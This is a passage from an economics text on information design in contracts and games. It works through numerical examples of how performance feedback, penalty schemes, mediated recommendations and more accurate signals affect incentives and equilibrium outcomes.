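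If she learns after the first task that her signal was good, she can no longer be penalized, so she shirks on the second. Effort on the second task lowers her expected penalty by 5 if the first signal was bad and by 0 if it was good. The first signal is bad one time in five, so effort on the second task lowers her expected penalty by 1 on average, just enough to cover its cost. As with the buyer at a price of 4, the constraint holds on average but not after each message.

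| Penalty | Does the worker learn the first signal? | Tasks she works on, on average | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 after each bad signal | Either way | 2 | 1.00 |
| 12.5 after two bad signals | No | 2 | 0.50 |
| 12.5 after two bad signals | Yes | 1.2 | 0.50 |
| 8 after two bad signals | No | 1 | 0.96 |
| 8 after two bad signals | Yes | 1.2 | 0.32 |

The last two rows show that feedback can raise effort if the penalty stays the same. With a penalty of 8, an uninformed worker does best to work on only one task. An informed worker works on the first task, and on the second if the first went badly. Lizzeri, Meyer and Persico (2002), in *The Incentive Effects of Interim Performance Evaluations*, found that feedback raises effort in this way in a wide range of cases. They also showed that when the employer chooses the best scheme for each situation, incentives cost less without feedback.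 In the example, no scheme with feedback can enforce effort on both tasks for less than 1.

The saving grows with the number of tasks. The employer can enforce effort on any number of tasks by imposing a single penalty only if every signal is bad. The total expected loss is always 0.5, because the one penalty deters shirking on every task. But the penalty grows fivefold with each added task and reaches 1,562.5 for five tasks, so the scheme is practical only if the worker can lose that much.

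Fuchs (2007), in *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations*, proves that a scheme of this kind is optimal when only the employer sees the results and the relationship has a fixed length. The parties destroy value only after the worst possible sequence of results, and the amount does not depend on how long the relationship lasts or how much they discount the future. With discounting, a penalty at the end deters shirking least on the first task, which is furthest from it, so a penalty large enough to deter shirking on that task is more than enough for the later ones.

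If the relationship has no fixed end, the employer can destroy value by firing the worker, since the relationship is worth something to both. Fuchs shows that the employer loses nothing by paying a constant wage and giving no feedback until the firing. The worker still learns a little from not having lost her job. An employer could also review her work only at fixed intervals. As both sides become very patient, reviews at longer and longer intervals bring payoffs arbitrarily close to what they could achieve if effort were visible.

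Fuchs suggests a tournament that can avoid any loss of value when there are two workers. In the example, if one worker's signal is good and the other's is bad, the worker with the bad signal pays the other 2.5. If both work, each pays as often as she receives. If one shirks while her colleague works, she pays with probability 0.48 and receives with probability 0.08, so she loses 1 on average, the same as the effort she saves. The employer pays the same total whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie.

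The idea that one punishment can deter many deviations goes back to *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991). The paper separates the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter periods between decisions, and shorter delays in reporting accumulated information. These changes all have the same effect when partners can see each other's actions. When partners see only noisy signals, a lower interest rate always helps cooperation, but the other two changes hurt it if the interest rate is already low. This is consistent with Kandori's result, which compares better and worse signals that arrive at the same times. Releasing two signals together every second period, instead of one each period, gives the players less information at some dates and more at others, so neither arrangement is a garbling of the other date by date.

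Feedback can also make later communication less informative. In *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (Kishishita and Tsujita, 2026), a manager decides how ambitious a project to give an employee, who knows more about the project's circumstances. The employee wants a more ambitious project than the manager does, and the gap grows with her potential, so good news about her potential makes her exaggerate more. Suppose the manager's ideal level of ambition is ω + θ and the employee's is ω + 3θ, where the circumstances ω are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and her potential θ is 0.05 or 0.11 with equal probability. She can credibly convey only whether ω is above or below some cutoff. If the firm publishes an accurate assessment of her potential, the manager's mean squared error is 0.050. If it publishes nothing, the error is 0.047, even though the manager knows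 less about her potential.

Kishishita and Tsujita prove that full disclosure is either optimal for every prior belief about potential or optimal for none. It is optimal when the conflict is small, because the employee still reveals a lot, and when the conflict is very large, because she reveals nothing anyway.

### When people move in turn

The theorem about equilibria that survive less disclosure compares one action with another. When people act at several dates, the comparison must be between whole plans. If the designer garbles each participant's messages individually at every date, and everybody can still behave as before, including in response to deviations, the same reasoning applies to plans. Nobody then gains by switching plans, so the behaviour is still a Nash equilibrium.

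Checking one date at a time can miss profitable deviations. Suppose the employer with two tasks charges a single penalty of 3.125 if at least one signal is bad. Shirking once raises the probability of the penalty from 0.36 to 0.68, so the worker's expected penalty rises by 1, exactly the effort cost she saves. Shirking twice raises the probability to 0.84, so her expected penalty rises by only 1.5 in total, while she saves 2. After shirking once, she privately knows that she will probably pay the penalty anyway. Fuchs points to this kind of private knowledge as the main technical difficulty in his problem.

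The second complication is what people believe after an unexpected event. Nash equilibrium allows any behaviour at points that play never reaches, but stricter concepts such as perfect Bayesian equilibrium require each person to act sensibly there too, given some belief about what happened. If a garbling merges two messages that arise only after a deviation, Bayes' rule does not determine how likely each was. Some average of the old beliefs will support the old response, but a strict enough concept may not allow that average.

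People may also produce the information themselves. Consider an inspector whose report is right three times in four without special effort, and nine times in ten if she makes an effort of 0.39. These figures fit an example by Tian in which hidden effort raises the accuracy of evidence. When both states are equally likely, she reports "good" and "poor" half the time each, however hard she works. Her pay can depend only on the report, so it cannot reward accuracy, and she makes no effort. She might make the effort if she were sure that the buyer would later discover the good's quality and if her pay could depend on that quality. The designer can disclose only garbled versions of the evidence that people have a reason to produce.

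When people move in turn, the designer can also disclose what earlier movers did. Makris and Renou (2021), in *Information Design in Multi-Stage Games*, give an example that we can retell with a builder and a client. The builder works carefully or carelessly, and then the client pays in full or in part:

| Builder's work | Client pays in full | Client pays in part |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | Builder 2, client 2 | Builder 0, client 1 |
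| Careless | Builder 3, client 0 | Builder 1, client 1 |

If the client cannot see the work, the builder does better by being careless whatever the client does, so the client pays in part and each gets 1. If the client can see it, careful work followed by full payment is an equilibrium, and each gets 2.

The builder can do better still if a mediator tosses a coin, privately tells the builder to be careful or careless, and then tells the client to pay in full if and only if the builder obeyed. A client told to pay in full thinks careful work has probability 1/2 and expects a payoff of 1, the same as from paying in part. A builder told to be careful gets 2 by obeying and 1 by disobeying, and a builder told to be careless gets 3 by obeying. The builder's average payoff is 2.5, the most any disclosure policy can achieve, because the client can always secure 1 by paying in part.

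The mediator's advice to the client has to depend on what the builder did, so it cannot be a complete plan given at the start. Roger Myerson made this point in 1986, in the paper that founded the theory of communication in multistage games. Makris and Renou define an extension of Bayes correlated equilibrium in which the mediator recommends an action after every possible history. Participants who have always obeyed must want to keep obeying. Those who have disobeyed may do what suits them, so obeying must be at least as good as any full plan of deviation.

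Whether the recommendation principle still holds depends on the equilibrium concept. Makris and Renou prove it for Bayes Nash equilibrium and for two versions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium, and their argument works for any concept that has a revelation principle. Tian proves a related principle for mechanisms with hidden actions, in which participants report their whole private history, not just their current type.

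Sequential equilibrium is the main exception. It requires beliefs after an unexpected event to be close to those that would arise if every player made rare mistakes. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky proved in 2021 that, under this concept, richer messages can sometimes support outcomes that recommendations alone cannot. They also showed that the principle holds in several important cases, including games with a single participant, with private information but no hidden actions, and with hidden actions but no private information. In general, some form of communication can support an outcome in sequential equilibrium exactly when recommendations that avoid *codominated* actions can support it in Nash equilibrium. Myerson's term refers, roughly, to actions that no reasonable belief could justify.

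### When a better source is worth less

A better signal can never hurt an employer who can garble it, but many employers cannot. Suppose the employer with two tasks replaces its private signal with a dashboard that the worker can see at any time. The dashboard is slightly more accurate: the probability of a bad result after effort falls from 0.2 to 0.18, while the probability after shirking stays at 0.6. But the worker now sees the first result before starting the second task, so a single penalty can no longer motivate effort on both. If the penalty still benefits nobody, the minimum cost of enforcing effort on both tasks rises from 0.5 to about 0.86.

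Tian (2026), in *Endogenous Information Design and Informational Evolution in Dynamic Economic Systems*, proves that, in general, a Blackwell-better technology can be worth strictly less to the designer, even when the designer chooses the best contract for each technology.

In Tian's counterexample, a firm hires an agent to run trials. Let a be how intensively the agent works, and χ how informative the trials are. The trials teach the public something about the technology, in an amount proportional to χa², and the firm must disclose at least a fixed share of the results. The agent dislikes this public learning more than the firm values it, perhaps because it helps the agent's rivals. The firm pays a bonus linked to the published results, which leads the agent to choose the a that the firm wants, and it must also compensate the agent for the cost of effort and of disclosure. Suppose the work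 itself is worth 2a to the firm, effort costs a²/2, each unit of public learning is worth 0.5 to the firm and costs the agent 1, and disclosure is automatic. The firm's payoff is then

2a − a²/2 − χa²/2.

If χ is 1, the best a is 1 and the firm earns 1. If χ is 3, the trials are more informative in Blackwell's sense for every a, but the best a is 0.5 and the firm earns only 0.5. More generally, in this example the firm's payoff falls as χ rises whenever it has to disclose some of the results and the agent's dislike of disclosure outweighs the firm's gain from it.

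Tian calls the missing condition *implementation replicability*. It requires that the better technology can reproduce any joint distribution of actions, public beliefs, payments and other relevant outcomes that the designer could bring about with the worse one. If it holds, the better technology is worth at least as much. In the example, a firm free to choose how much to disclose could publish the results of the better trials at a third of full intensity. The public would then learn exactly as much as from the worse trials, and the firm would earn 1 again.

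Replication can fail if disclosure is mandatory, adding noise is banned, or participants see the raw signals themselves. Matching current payoffs is also not enough, as Tian points out in work on dynamic mechanisms, because the change in disclosure may alter what people want to do later. For example, even if the employer with the dashboard copied the old penalties exactly, the worker would still stop working after a good first result.
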